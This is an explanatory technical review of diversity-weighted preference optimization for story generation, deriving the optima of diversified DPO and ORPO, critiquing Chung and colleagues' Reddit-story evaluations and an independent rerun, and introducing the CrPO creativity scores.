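Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, published the general formula for one pair, in which the log of the ratio of the two weights is added to the log-odds of the label. They wanted weights that cancel the effect of wrong labels, and diversity plays no part in their paper. The step from one pair to all the responses to a prompt is an original derivation, not a published result. It is short, because each deviation weight belongs to a single response. The loss on every pair therefore reaches its minimum under the same policy, which is the ordinary DPO optimum with $r+\log\omega$ in place of $r$:

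$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\omega(y)^{1/\beta}$$

In the four-story example, D has a weight of 2.8 and B has a weight of 0.4, so a reader who prefers D to B counts as 2.8 readers and one who prefers B counts as 0.4. If 80% of readers prefer B, D still leads by 0.56 to 0.32 in the weighted labels. D stays ahead as long as more than one reader in eight prefers it. Chung and colleagues want the model to learn from rare, high-quality responses, but at this optimum a rare response needs very little support from readers.

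Story A, with a weight of 0, does even worse. Preferences for A don't affect the loss, but preferences for B, C or D over A still do, so the loss keeps falling as A becomes less probable. At the optimum the model never writes A, even if most readers like it best. A minimum weight of 0.1 makes the penalty on A finite.

The formula assumes that readers follow Bradley–Terry and that the model can set the probability of each response separately. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) covers more general preferences, for which the DPO optimum usually has no closed form and the condition that defines it depends on how often each response is sampled for comparison. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) instead drops the assumption about the model. In its example, responses *a*, *b* and *c* have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has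 a single parameter. Raising this parameter makes *a* more probable and *b* less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between *a* and *c*, training raises the parameter because readers prefer *a* to *c*. The model ends up favouring *a* over *b*, even though *b* has the highest reward, and its average reward is lower than before training.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible stories, so it cannot adjust the probability of every story independently. Changing a pair's weight changes how much that pair counts in the total loss, just as adding comparisons does. Deviation weights can therefore have side effects on stories outside the pair.

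### The effect of β

The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the optimum extremely sensitive to the weights. Chung and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, which raises the ratio between two weights to the tenth power. C's weight is twice B's, so the weighting multiplies C's odds relative to B by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. D's weight is 3.5 times C's, so it multiplies D's odds relative to C by $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000.

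Real training doesn't change the mix of stories nearly this much, partly because the factor applies to one exact text. The stories in the training set average 502 words, or perhaps 650 tokens, so making a whole story 1,024 times more probable requires raising the probability of each token by only about 1% on average. A model could do that for C without writing noticeably more stories like C. The optimum would change the whole mix only if readers had compared all the stories the model might write, and each story had its own weight.

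Training also slows down as it proceeds. The slope of a pair's weighted loss with respect to $u$ has size $\omega\,\sigma(-u)$, which falls from half of $\omega$ at $u=0$ to under 5% of $\omega$ at $u=3$. Chung and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a maximum learning rate of 0.000005. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains small additions to them.

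Lowering $\beta$ improves a model only up to a point. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares seven values of $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.002 at a fixed learning rate. Ordinary DPO had its best average benchmark score at about 0.02, and its score fell sharply at lower values. Under the ideal formula, doubling a weight at $\beta = 0.02$ would produce a factor of about $10^{15}$. The best value for fiction may be different, because these were general benchmarks and, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the best $\beta$ depends on the model and the data.

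Changing $\beta$ doesn't change how much rarity counts relative to readers' preferences, because $\beta$ divides both $r$ and $\log\omega$. A developer can adjust that balance by raising the weights to a power $\gamma$. With $\omega^{\gamma}$ in the loss, the reward becomes $r+\gamma\log\omega$, and with $\gamma=\beta=0.1$, doubling a weight only doubles the odds at the optimum. In the four-story example, the weights of B, C and D would then be 0.91, 0.98 and 1.11 before any further rescaling, so training would be close to ordinary DPO.

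### The imitation term in diversified ORPO

In the imitation term of diversified ORPO, the exponent $1/\beta$ doesn't appear. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the share of winners that are $y$. For winners of equal length, the weighted imitation term is proportional to

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\omega(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A sum of this form is smallest when the model's probabilities are proportional to the coefficients in front of the logarithms:

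$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,\omega(y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)\,\omega(y')}$$

The target is thus the distribution of winners multiplied by the weight, so doubling a story's weight doubles its odds. When lengths differ, longer stories count for less because the term averages over tokens. Suppose B accounts for 50% of the winners, C for 30% and D for 20%. Weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8 change these shares to 20%, 24% and 56%.

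The preference term, which Chung and colleagues gave a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.25, pulls the model away from this target by widening the gap between winners and losers. Even so, the imitation term alone roughly explains why the same weights could have a weaker effect in diversified ORPO than at the DPO optimum.

### One label per pair

No pair in Chung and colleagues' training data has conflicting labels from different readers. The loss is $-2.8\log\sigma(u)$ for a pair won by D and $-0.4\log\sigma(u)$ for a pair won by B, and both keep falling as $u$ grows. A model flexible enough to rank every winner far above its loser can bring all the losses close to zero, so every set of positive weights favours the same perfect fit.

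Many different models can also fit the preference data perfectly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, describe a reference model that writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never writes $y_3$. The only label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the trained model writes $y_1$ with probability $a$ and $y_2$ with probability $b$, the loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$, which is at its minimum when $b=0$, for any $a>0$. A model that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore fits as well as one that always writes $y_1$. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the preference data.

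Deviation weighting doesn't remove this freedom. If D beats A, a model that has stopped writing A fits the pair perfectly, even if it rarely writes D.

The weights affect how quickly the model fits each pair. If $u$ could change separately for each pair, a weight of 2.8 would have the same effect under plain gradient descent as training 2.8 times as long. After 10 units of training time, $u$ would be 3.25 for a pair won by D (a 96% probability that the winner is better) and 1.31 for a pair won by B (79%). After 1,000 units, both probabilities would be above 99.7%. The difference in $u$ would settle near $\log 7$, about 1.9, which would be small compared with $u$.

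Real networks show a similar pattern. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to classify pictures as cats or dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. The same was true when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could still fit every training example.

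They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses the effect of weights mathematically for linear classifiers. When a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent converges to the same boundary whatever the positive weights, and the weights change only how fast it gets there. When no classifier can separate the data, the weights help to determine the final solution. Preference data with one label per pair is more like the separable case, while data with many conflicting labels per pair is like the inseparable one, because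 no model can agree with every reader and the compromise depends on the weights.

If these results carry over from classifiers to story-writing, the number of epochs partly determines how diverse the model's stories are. Chung and colleagues trained diversified DPO for three epochs and diversified ORPO for four, so they probably stopped while the weights still mattered. Much longer training might bring diversified DPO closer to ordinary DPO. But if a model can't fit all 210,665 pairs, the weights have a lasting effect, because fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse.

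Pairs with a weight of 0 are an exception, because leaving them out has a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of one class changed the network's predictions in a way that reweighting could not undo. The effect of weighting one pair at 0.4 and another at 2.8 may fade with training, but the effect of weighting one at 0 and another at 0.4 should not. In their experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserved some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

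### Spreading a distribution or shifting it

In the ORPO example above, the target was no more even than the original distribution. Story D now made up about half of the output, as story B had before. Favouring rare responses can therefore leave a model as repetitive as it was, only repeating different responses.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten people answer the house prompt. Nine write nearly the same ghost story, at distances of 0.1 from each other, and the tenth writes the comedy about bees, at a distance of 0.8 from all nine. Each ghost story has a deviation of $(8\times0.1+0.8)/9=0.18$, and the comedy has a deviation of 0.8. The rescaling that Chung and colleagues use gives the ghost stories a weight of 0 and the comedy a weight of 10. The prompt therefore affects training only if the comedy wins its one pair, and then only through that pair.

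With a floor of 0.1 on the final weights, the ghost stories have a combined weight of 0.9, and the comedy still has $10/10.9$, or about 92%, of the total. If all ten stories won equally often, the imitation term in diversified ORPO would train the model to write the comedy about 92% of the time.

To see what this does to diversity, let $s$ be the share of comedies in the model's output, and suppose that two comedies are also 0.1 apart. The expected distance between two responses is then

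$$0.1+1.4\,s(1-s)$$

| Share of comedies | Expected distance |
|---|---|
| 10% (ordinary imitation) | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 92% (weights with the floor) | 0.21 |
| 100% (weights without the floor) | 0.10 |

A weight 100 times that of each ghost story is too large and makes the output slightly less diverse than before, whereas a factor of nine would have produced an even split and nearly doubled the diversity. At the DPO optimum with $\beta=0.1$, the factor of 100 becomes $10^{20}$, and the ghost stories disappear even with the floor.

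The result is better when the rare stories differ from each other. Suppose seven people write the ghost story, and the other three write a comedy, a courtroom drama and a romance, each at a distance of 0.8 from every other story. Those three have weights of 3.33 each, and the ghost stories have weights of 0. If the trained model writes the three rare kinds equally often, the expected distance between two responses rises from 0.44 to 0.57, even though the model no longer writes the ghost story. The case for deviation weighting depends on human stories being unusual in many different ways, as they are in this example.

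Even after training on thousands of prompts, a model can learn to shift all its stories in the same direction rather than vary them. A new prompt comes without human responses or weights, so the model relies on whatever the heavily weighted winners in training had in common. If those winners were unusual in different ways, the model may have learnt to vary its stories, but if most were comic or in the second person, it may write that kind of story for every prompt. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs to measure how far the model's responses are from each other as well as from typical human stories.

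Methods that change the entropy of the model spread its output more directly. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the entropy part of the KL penalty by a coefficient $\alpha$, much as Slocum and colleagues do. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/\alpha}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

so an $\alpha$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With $\alpha=1.2$, entropy rose from 1.32 under ordinary DPO to 1.72, and the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Their main interest was in values below 1, which sharpen the distribution.

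But raising the entropy wouldn't help with the ten stories. If the model writes each of them 10% of the time and readers like them equally, the entropy is already at its maximum, and the optimum is the same for every $\alpha$. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so nine near-copies count as nine different responses. Deviation weights do take similarity into account, and they favour the comedy, but they don't set a point at which there are enough comedies.

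The weight can't do this because it measures distance from fixed human texts, not from what the model currently writes. The comedy's weight stays at 10 whether the model never writes comedies or writes little else. On-policy versions such as Diversified GRPO avoid this problem.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO by Zhou and colleagues (2024), does use the current model to set its weights. It gives more weight to responses the model is likely to write, in order to imitate on-policy training with a fixed dataset. This is nearly the opposite of deviation weighting, which can put most of the emphasis on texts the model would hardly ever produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disputes the theory behind WPO's weights but reports that WPO consistently outperformed ordinary DPO, which is a reason for caution about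 deviation weights.

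## Testing diversified DPO and ORPO on Reddit stories

Chung and colleagues tested deviation weighting by training two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the same Reddit stories with and without it. Each diversified version wrote more varied stories than its ordinary counterpart, at least in the kind of variety it targeted, and usually lost little or no quality. The scores behind this result depend heavily on the same embeddings and votes used in training, so the human evaluation is important despite its small size.

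### Training and sampling

All training used LoRA with a rank of 128, which sets the size of the added matrices, and an alpha of 256, which scales their effect. Chung and colleagues first ran SFT for one epoch and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. From that checkpoint, they trained DPO and diversified DPO for three epochs with $\beta=0.1$. ORPO and diversified ORPO started from the base model instead, so they were trained for four epochs, with $\lambda=0.25$. Each diversified model therefore differs from its ordinary counterpart only in the deviation weighting, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of the method.

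The researchers took 1,000 prompts from the test set and sampled four stories per prompt from each model at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the results with human stories from the test set, the official instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral, and four other models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The versions of these four date from October 2024 to early 2025. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* pointed out soon afterwards that GPT-4.5 was missing from the comparison. None of the four is still current, so the results can't show how diversified DPO would compare with today's best models.

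GPT-4o appeared twice. In the second version, the prompt included its earlier stories and asked for something far from them in plot and style.

Chung and colleagues measured semantic diversity with jina-embeddings-v3 and style diversity with Style-Embedding. To measure quality, they fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to predict a story's vote score from the prompt and the text. Raw votes made training unstable because a few stories had thousands, so they took logarithms repeatedly and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a story with 2 votes scores −0.05, one with 6 votes scores 0.40, and the most popular story, with 23,079 votes, scores 1.

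### Results on quality and diversity

The existing instruction-tuned models all had high quality scores and low diversity. The human stories had lower quality scores but far higher diversity. SFT on the Reddit data gave the lowest quality, with diversity between that of the instruction-tuned models and the human stories. Ordinary DPO and ORPO then raised quality but either kept diversity the same or reduced it. DPO raised quality more than ORPO did but often left less diversity.

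Every model trained on Reddit stories, including the ordinary SFT and DPO models, was more diverse than every existing model, even GPT-4o when asked for something different. Chung and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, in which many people answer the same prompt. This fits the Olmo results, which suggest that SFT on stories by thousands of people should narrow a model less than SFT on the output of one or two. It also means that comparing diversified DPO with GPT-4o mostly measures the effect of the data, and only the comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the deviation weighting.

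The failure of the diversity prompt is less conclusive. Jain and colleagues got much larger gains with a request that listed the creative elements to change. The test here gave GPT-4o a vaguer request and used embeddings to score the results.

Content weights increased semantic diversity over ordinary DPO, style weights increased style diversity, and the combined weights increased both. The effect on quality depended on the base model:

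| Weights in diversified DPO | Quality against ordinary DPO, Llama | Quality against ordinary DPO, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Lower | Same or higher |
| Style | Same or higher | Lower |
| Both | Same or higher | Same or higher |

There is no obvious reason for content weights to harm one model and style weights the other. Chung and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern. For a developer choosing among the three, the combined weights look safest because they did not reduce quality on either model. Diversified ORPO behaved similarly, increasing the targeted kind of diversity with a small loss of quality.

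Llama with diversified DPO and combined weights was the best model overall. Its semantic diversity was close to that of the human stories, and its style diversity was slightly lower. Its quality score was only slightly below that of GPT-4o with the diversity prompt. Since the SFT models were less diverse than the human stories, the weighted loss probably recovered some variety that SFT had left out, as well as preventing a further drop in diversity. But the experiment doesn't measure the untuned base models, so it can't show how much of their variety the weighted loss restored.

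Human diversity is also an imperfect target because the filters keep very short replies. Almost any embedding places a one-line joke far from a 900-word ghost story, so some of the human diversity may come from comments that nobody would want a story model to imitate.

The Decoder summarised the results as a 23% gain in diversity with a 5% loss of quality. Chung and colleagues plot their results but don't tabulate them, and they give neither figure in their text. The quality scale also has an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage loss on it would mean little.

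### Scores that share the training signals

The embedding models that set the deviation weights also score the diversity of the finished models. Suppose jina-embeddings-v3 places stories with different settings far apart but stories that differ only in their endings close together. Stories with unusual settings would then get more weight, the model would learn to vary its settings, and its diversity score would rise even if every story ended the same way. The model doesn't receive the distances during training, so it is unlikely to exploit the embedding deliberately, but it can still fail to vary the features that the embedding misses.

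As a partial check, Chung and colleagues used three measures that played no part in the weights: how well a compression program can shrink the combined stories, the length of the word sequences that two stories share, and the proportion of short word sequences that are unique. Models trained with content weights tended to improve on these too. However, these measures only detect repeated wording, and they can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 scored very well on all three despite having lower semantic diversity than the DPO and ORPO models, apparently because it used headings, bullet points and other formatting that the other models did not.

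*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* describes emotional arcs and types of opening that still became more alike under training methods meant to preserve diversity, which gives some reason to suspect a blind spot. The claim concerns such methods in general, so it is only indirect evidence about diversified DPO.

The quality score is circular in a similar way. Votes determined which stories were winners, and a model that predicts votes then scored the results. That model is also not very accurate. On held-out human stories, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The average error was 0.39, nearly as large as the gap between a story with two votes and one with six. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a story's text doesn't show how many people saw it.

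Averaging over 4,000 stories removes most of the random error, so even a small difference between two models' predicted votes can be real. It doesn't remove a bias that affects all of one model's stories, such as the preference for length that Fein and colleagues found in reward models trained without a control for it. The reward model was also trained only on human stories, though here it mostly scored machine-written ones. Even Fein and colleagues' best reward model did little better than chance at predicting which GPT-written stories crowd-workers would prefer. The Decoder adds that upvotes don't measure consistency or professional standards of writing. A quality score "close to GPT-4o's" is therefore weak evidence that the stories are as good as GPT-4o's.

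### Blind human judgements

Chung and colleagues had human judges compare diversified DPO, with combined weights, against GPT-4o and against ordinary DPO, using 50 prompts for each comparison. For each prompt, a judge saw two sets of four stories without knowing which model wrote which, then chose the set with the most interesting, highest-quality writing and the set that was more diverse. Judges could also answer that it was hard to decide. Three people judged each prompt, and the majority decided the result. Agreement between judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

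| Opponent | Question | Diversified DPO won | Opponent won | Neither | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Best story | 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | More diverse | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary DPO | Best story | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0.27 |
| Ordinary DPO | More diverse | 62% | 26% | 12% | 0.12 |

The paper's examples make the unanimous result easy to believe. One prompt is about a teleporter that carries a small risk of demonic possession. In three of GPT-4o's four stories, a traveller arrives and notices something wrong with a reflection. In one diversified DPO story, a husband eating badly cooked eggs with his wife fails to persuade her to try the new teleporter and changes the subject to blackberry bread. In another, a businessman who sells teleporters learns that a rival has revived a dead pig. Not all the extra variety is welcome, since some of the stories drift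 from the prompt.

Only the comparison with ordinary DPO tests the weights, and there the evidence is weaker. The difference on best story, 25 prompts to 17, was not significant. The difference on diversity, 31 to 13, was significant at $p<0.001$ according to Chung and colleagues. They used a test for two separate samples, although both win rates come from the same 50 prompts and a win for one model is a loss for the other. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split 44 decided prompts at least this unevenly, gives a $p$ of about 0.01. The difference is therefore still significant, but less strongly than reported.

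An agreement of 0.12 means the judges often disagreed about which set was more diverse. Random disagreement would tend to push the totals towards a tie, so it doesn't explain a result of 31 to 13. But the low agreement does suggest that the difference is hard to see in a typical set of four stories. A user who asked for four stories would probably notice the change from GPT-4o at once, but might not notice the change from ordinary DPO.

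The judges were five of the paper's authors, all with years of experience in computational creative writing. Hiding the model names protects against open favouritism, but people who have spent months reading a model's output may still recognise it. The judges read 100-word summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because eight full stories would have been too much for one judgement. These summaries keep the plot but replace the prose, so they would probably hide slips like the one in a full-text example from diversified DPO, where Admiral Elys notices the admiral's eyes glaze over.

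The wording of the quality question also favours a varied model. The expected best of four draws from a normal distribution is about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If one model's stories have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of four will average 1.03 for the first and 1.24 for the second. The judges would tend to prefer the second model, even though its typical story is worse. Such a model may suit a writer who wants several ideas and will keep one, but it is less useful to someone who asks for a single story. The 68% to 24% win over GPT-4o doesn't show which model writes better on average.

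The human evaluation resolves much of the objection about reused embeddings as it applies to content. Judges who saw no embedding distances found the plots from diversified DPO more varied than those from ordinary DPO, though the difference was not easy to see. The evaluation could not test style, because the summaries removed it. All the evidence that style weights produce stories readers would take for the work of different people still comes from the embedding model that set those weights.

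### Fewer responses per prompt

Collecting many responses to each prompt is expensive, so Chung and colleagues also trained Llama with the number of responses per prompt limited to four or more. They compared ordinary DPO with diversified DPO using the combined weights. At every limit above four, diversified DPO had more diversity than ordinary DPO and about the same or slightly lower quality. At a limit of four, its quality score fell noticeably.

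They suspected the pairs with a weight of 0, which make up a larger share of the data when groups are small, and tried two repairs:

| Repair, at four responses per prompt | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 | Back to the level of ordinary DPO | Lower than without the repair, mainly in content; still above ordinary DPO |
| Choose the most popular stories as winners | Above ordinary DPO | Lower in both content and style; still well above ordinary DPO |

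The success of the floor supports their explanation, because giving the missing pairs only a tenth of the ordinary weight was enough to recover the lost quality. One would also expect this from the experiments on importance weighting. The second repair instead gives the model better stories to learn from, but popular stories are probably less unusual on average, which would explain the loss of diversity.

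The ablation does not establish that four responses per prompt are enough, although The Decoder reported the finding in roughly those terms. At least three-quarters of the prompts in the paired training set already have four responses or fewer, so if the ablation started from that set, the limit changed at most a quarter of the prompts. Many of the prompts with four or fewer responses have only two and may produce no zero weights. A dataset with exactly four responses to every prompt would have zero weights in every group instead of in a minority of them, so a developer who builds one should plan on a floor for the weights from the start.

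### The comparison with DivPO

The same experiment included DivPO, which pairs rare responses from among the best with typical responses from among the worst and does not weight the loss. Chung and colleagues found that diversified DPO was more diverse than DivPO at every limit they compared. DivPO was usually slightly more diverse than ordinary DPO, and its quality scores tended to be slightly higher than those of both other methods.

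The comparison gave DivPO little opportunity to select for diversity. DivPO first keeps the top and bottom 25% of responses by quality, then selects among those by diversity. Most prompts have too few responses for that, so Chung and colleagues relaxed the quality filter until it supplied enough stories to keep the datasets similar in size. For a prompt with eight responses and a limit of four, the top and bottom quarters contain two stories each, and all four go into training, which leaves the diversity step nothing to choose between. Under their rules, that step has an effect only when a prompt has more than twice as many responses as the limit, which means more than eight for a limit of four and more than 24 for a limit of 12.

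For most prompts, then, "DivPO" meant pairing popular stories with unpopular ones. That would explain its good quality scores and its small gain in diversity. The result shows that diversified DPO has an advantage when there are few responses per prompt, but it is poor evidence about which method would do better with 50. Chung and colleagues also argue that their method uses all the data while DivPO discards some, but a pair with a weight of 0 contributes no more to training than a discarded one.

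### An independent rerun

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos appear to have published the only independent rerun so far, using diversified DPO as a baseline for their own method, DivLM. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the released code, the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of epochs, and weights for both content and style. They used 3,000 training prompts instead of 95,805 and limited stories to 700 tokens instead of 2,048. They sampled ten stories for each of 100 test prompts. For 30 prompts, three people rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

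The table also includes DQO, another method that trains for diversity and quality together. The automatic quality score averages four checks by a language model: coherence, following the prompt, telling a complete story, and leaving out remarks that are not part of the story.

| Model | Automatic quality (0–1) | Complete stories | Cosine distance | Human rating, quality | Human rating, diversity |
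|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | 0.922 | 72.6% | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.983 | 98.3% | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Diversified DPO | 0.534 | 1.7% | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.990 | 98.5% | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

The rerun supports the original result on diversity. Diversified DPO had the highest cosine distance of any model, measured with all-mpnet-base-v2, which was not one of the two embedding models used to set the weights. Its distance was 79% of that of human stories for the same prompts (0.297), compared with 42% for Llama Instruct. Its stories also covered more genres, tones and narrative styles than Llama Instruct's. The rerun is the best available answer to the worry about reused embeddings, but it didn't include an ordinary DPO model for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of training on Reddit stories.

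The two studies report very different story quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that fewer than 2% of the stories were complete and that about 60% contained text outside the story. The extra text may come from the data, since people who post stories on Reddit often add a note to their readers, and the filters that Chung and colleagues used would let most of those notes through. The 700-token limit must have cut off some endings, but it alone is unlikely to explain why so few stories were complete. Reddit stories average about 650 tokens, so more than half would probably fit, and 72.6% of Llama Instruct's stories were complete under the same limit. Perhaps the model never learnt where to stop, either because training cut the longer stories short or because 3,000 prompts were too few.

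The original quality result came from a much larger training set, so the rerun doesn't refute it. But the rerun shows that someone can follow the released code and end up with a model whose stories readers dislike. It also makes the original evaluation's use of summaries look like a more serious problem, because a judge who reads Claude's summary of a plot may never learn that the story breaks off mid-sentence.

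The human ratings cast doubt on embedding scores in general as a measure of diversity. People rated the diversity of diversified DPO's stories 2.95 and DQO's 2.82, a small difference given that the models' cosine distances were 0.236 and 0.135. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers are reluctant to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad. If so, a method that increases distance by giving up quality will raise readers' diversity ratings less than its embedding scores imply.

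There appear to be no published tests of diversified DPO or ORPO on models with more than eight billion parameters, or on base models newer than Llama 3.1. Chung and colleagues also trained only on a fixed set of stories, although they note that many low-diversity models went through on-policy training. Albalak and colleagues adapted the method for on-policy training as Diversified GRPO, which can also multiply the reward by a further term for distance from a fixed set of reference responses. Diversified GRPO uses no preference pairs, so its results would not show whether the original weighted loss works on-policy.

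## Weighting by novelty, surprise and quality as well as difference

A deviation weight measures only how far a story lies from the other responses to its prompt, so a confused story can get the same weight as an inventive one. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) added scores for novelty, surprise and quality. Their method, CrPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weighted sum of these scores and a diversity score, all calculated for the preferred response. The added scores mostly changed the models' responses in the intended directions. But much of the improvement over existing models came from the training data, and human judges showed no clear preference for CrPO's responses over those of ordinary DPO.

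### A sum of four scores

Writing $u$ for the bracket in the DPO loss, as before, the CrPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CrPO}}=-\big(\lambda_d\,\delta+\lambda_n\,\nu+\lambda_s\,\xi+\lambda_q\,\rho\big)\log\sigma(u)$$

Here $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\rho$ are the winner's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the four coefficients $\lambda$, which Ismayilzada and colleagues call injection weights. Setting $\lambda_d=1$ and the others to 0 leaves only the diversity score, so the method becomes diversified DPO.

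The match is not exact, because CrPO omits the last step of Chung and colleagues' rescaling, which makes a prompt's weights add up to its number of responses. Ismayilzada and colleagues also don't say whether they rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt or across the whole dataset. If they rescale within each prompt, the four stories about the inherited house would keep the same relative weights as before, and A would still get 0. If they rescale across the dataset, a story would get 0 only if it were the least unusual of all, and prompts with varied responses would count for more than prompts with similar ones.

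Adding scores is also more lenient than the geometric mean that Chung and colleagues used to combine content and style. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and three texts have won their pairs:

| Winner | Diversity | Novelty | Surprise | Quality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumble of unrelated sentences | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Comedy about bees | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
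| Conventional ghost story | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The jumble gets the highest weight even though its quality score is zero. A geometric mean would give it a weight of zero. In practice, the human labels offer some protection because a jumble is seldom the preferred response in a pair, but researchers lose that protection when they use the same scores to evaluate a finished model.

### What the scores measure and what they can get wrong

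The diversity score is the winning response's deviation, measured only against the other preferred responses to the prompt, $Y_x$. Like any deviation measure, it can be high because a response is off-topic rather than creative.

Novelty depends on the words inside a text. Divergent semantic integration (DSI) is the mean distance between the embeddings of all pairs of distinct words, and the novelty score is its difference from the DSI of the preferred responses:

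$$\nu=\big|\mathrm{DSI}(y_w)-\mathrm{DSI}(Y_x)\big|$$

If "bees", "parlour" and "solicitor" lie at distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 from each other, a text containing only those words has a DSI of 0.8. Against a reference value of 0.7, its novelty is 0.1. (The published formula for DSI divides by the number of words instead of the number of pairs, which would make it grow with length, but the reported scores of 0.04 to 0.10 fit an average over pairs.)

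Because of the absolute value, a text with a DSI of 0.6, perhaps a paragraph in which every word concerns rain, also has a novelty of 0.1. A list of random words could score well too, and so could a familiar plot told with an unusually wide vocabulary. The score compares a text only with the other preferred responses to the same prompt, and it compares how widely their words range, not what happens in them.

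Surprise is perplexity under a separate model $S$, for which Ismayilzada and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\xi=2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P_S(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose $S$ gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. Their negative logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a mean of 4, so the perplexity is $2^4=16$. The paper's formula leaves out the division by $T$, but without it even this short answer would score 65,536, far above the reported averages.

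Misspellings, broken grammar and incoherence all raise perplexity. One highly rated answer in the training data contains the word "innivating", which alone would probably raise its surprise score. The measure can also miss real surprises written in ordinary words, such as "The grandmother who had left her the house was still living in it."

Outliers also distort the rescaled scores. Perplexities of 20, 40, 60 and 1,000 become 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 1, so one garbled answer takes nearly all the weight. Taking logarithms first would give 0, 0.18, 0.28 and 1.

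The quality score comes from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B-v0.2, a public reward model. Raw scores of −4, 2 and 8 would be rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. A general reward model can reward polish or length rather than quality, and can give low scores to rough, strange writing that people find creative.

### Creativity tests as training data

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on a new dataset, MuCE (Multitask Creativity Evaluation), which contains over 200,000 human responses from more than 30 psychological assessments of creativity. They collected it from creativity researchers and peer-reviewed studies that had shared their data. Participants thought of new uses for a knife, proposed scientific hypotheses, finished a sentence or wrote a story around three given words. At least two people rated each response for creativity. The researchers dropped raters whose judgements carried little information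 and combined the remaining ratings into a score from 10 to 50.

For preference tuning they used only English responses on which all raters agreed, and removed those with scores below 20. They then paired responses to the same prompt, using a score margin of 5. The resulting data look very different from the Reddit stories:

| | Reddit stories | MuCE preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 210,665 | 42,058 |
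| Prompts | 95,805 | 142 |
| Mean pairs per prompt | 2.2 | 296 |
| Basis of the labels | Readers' votes | Ratings of creativity |
| Usual length | About 500 words | Often one or a few sentences |

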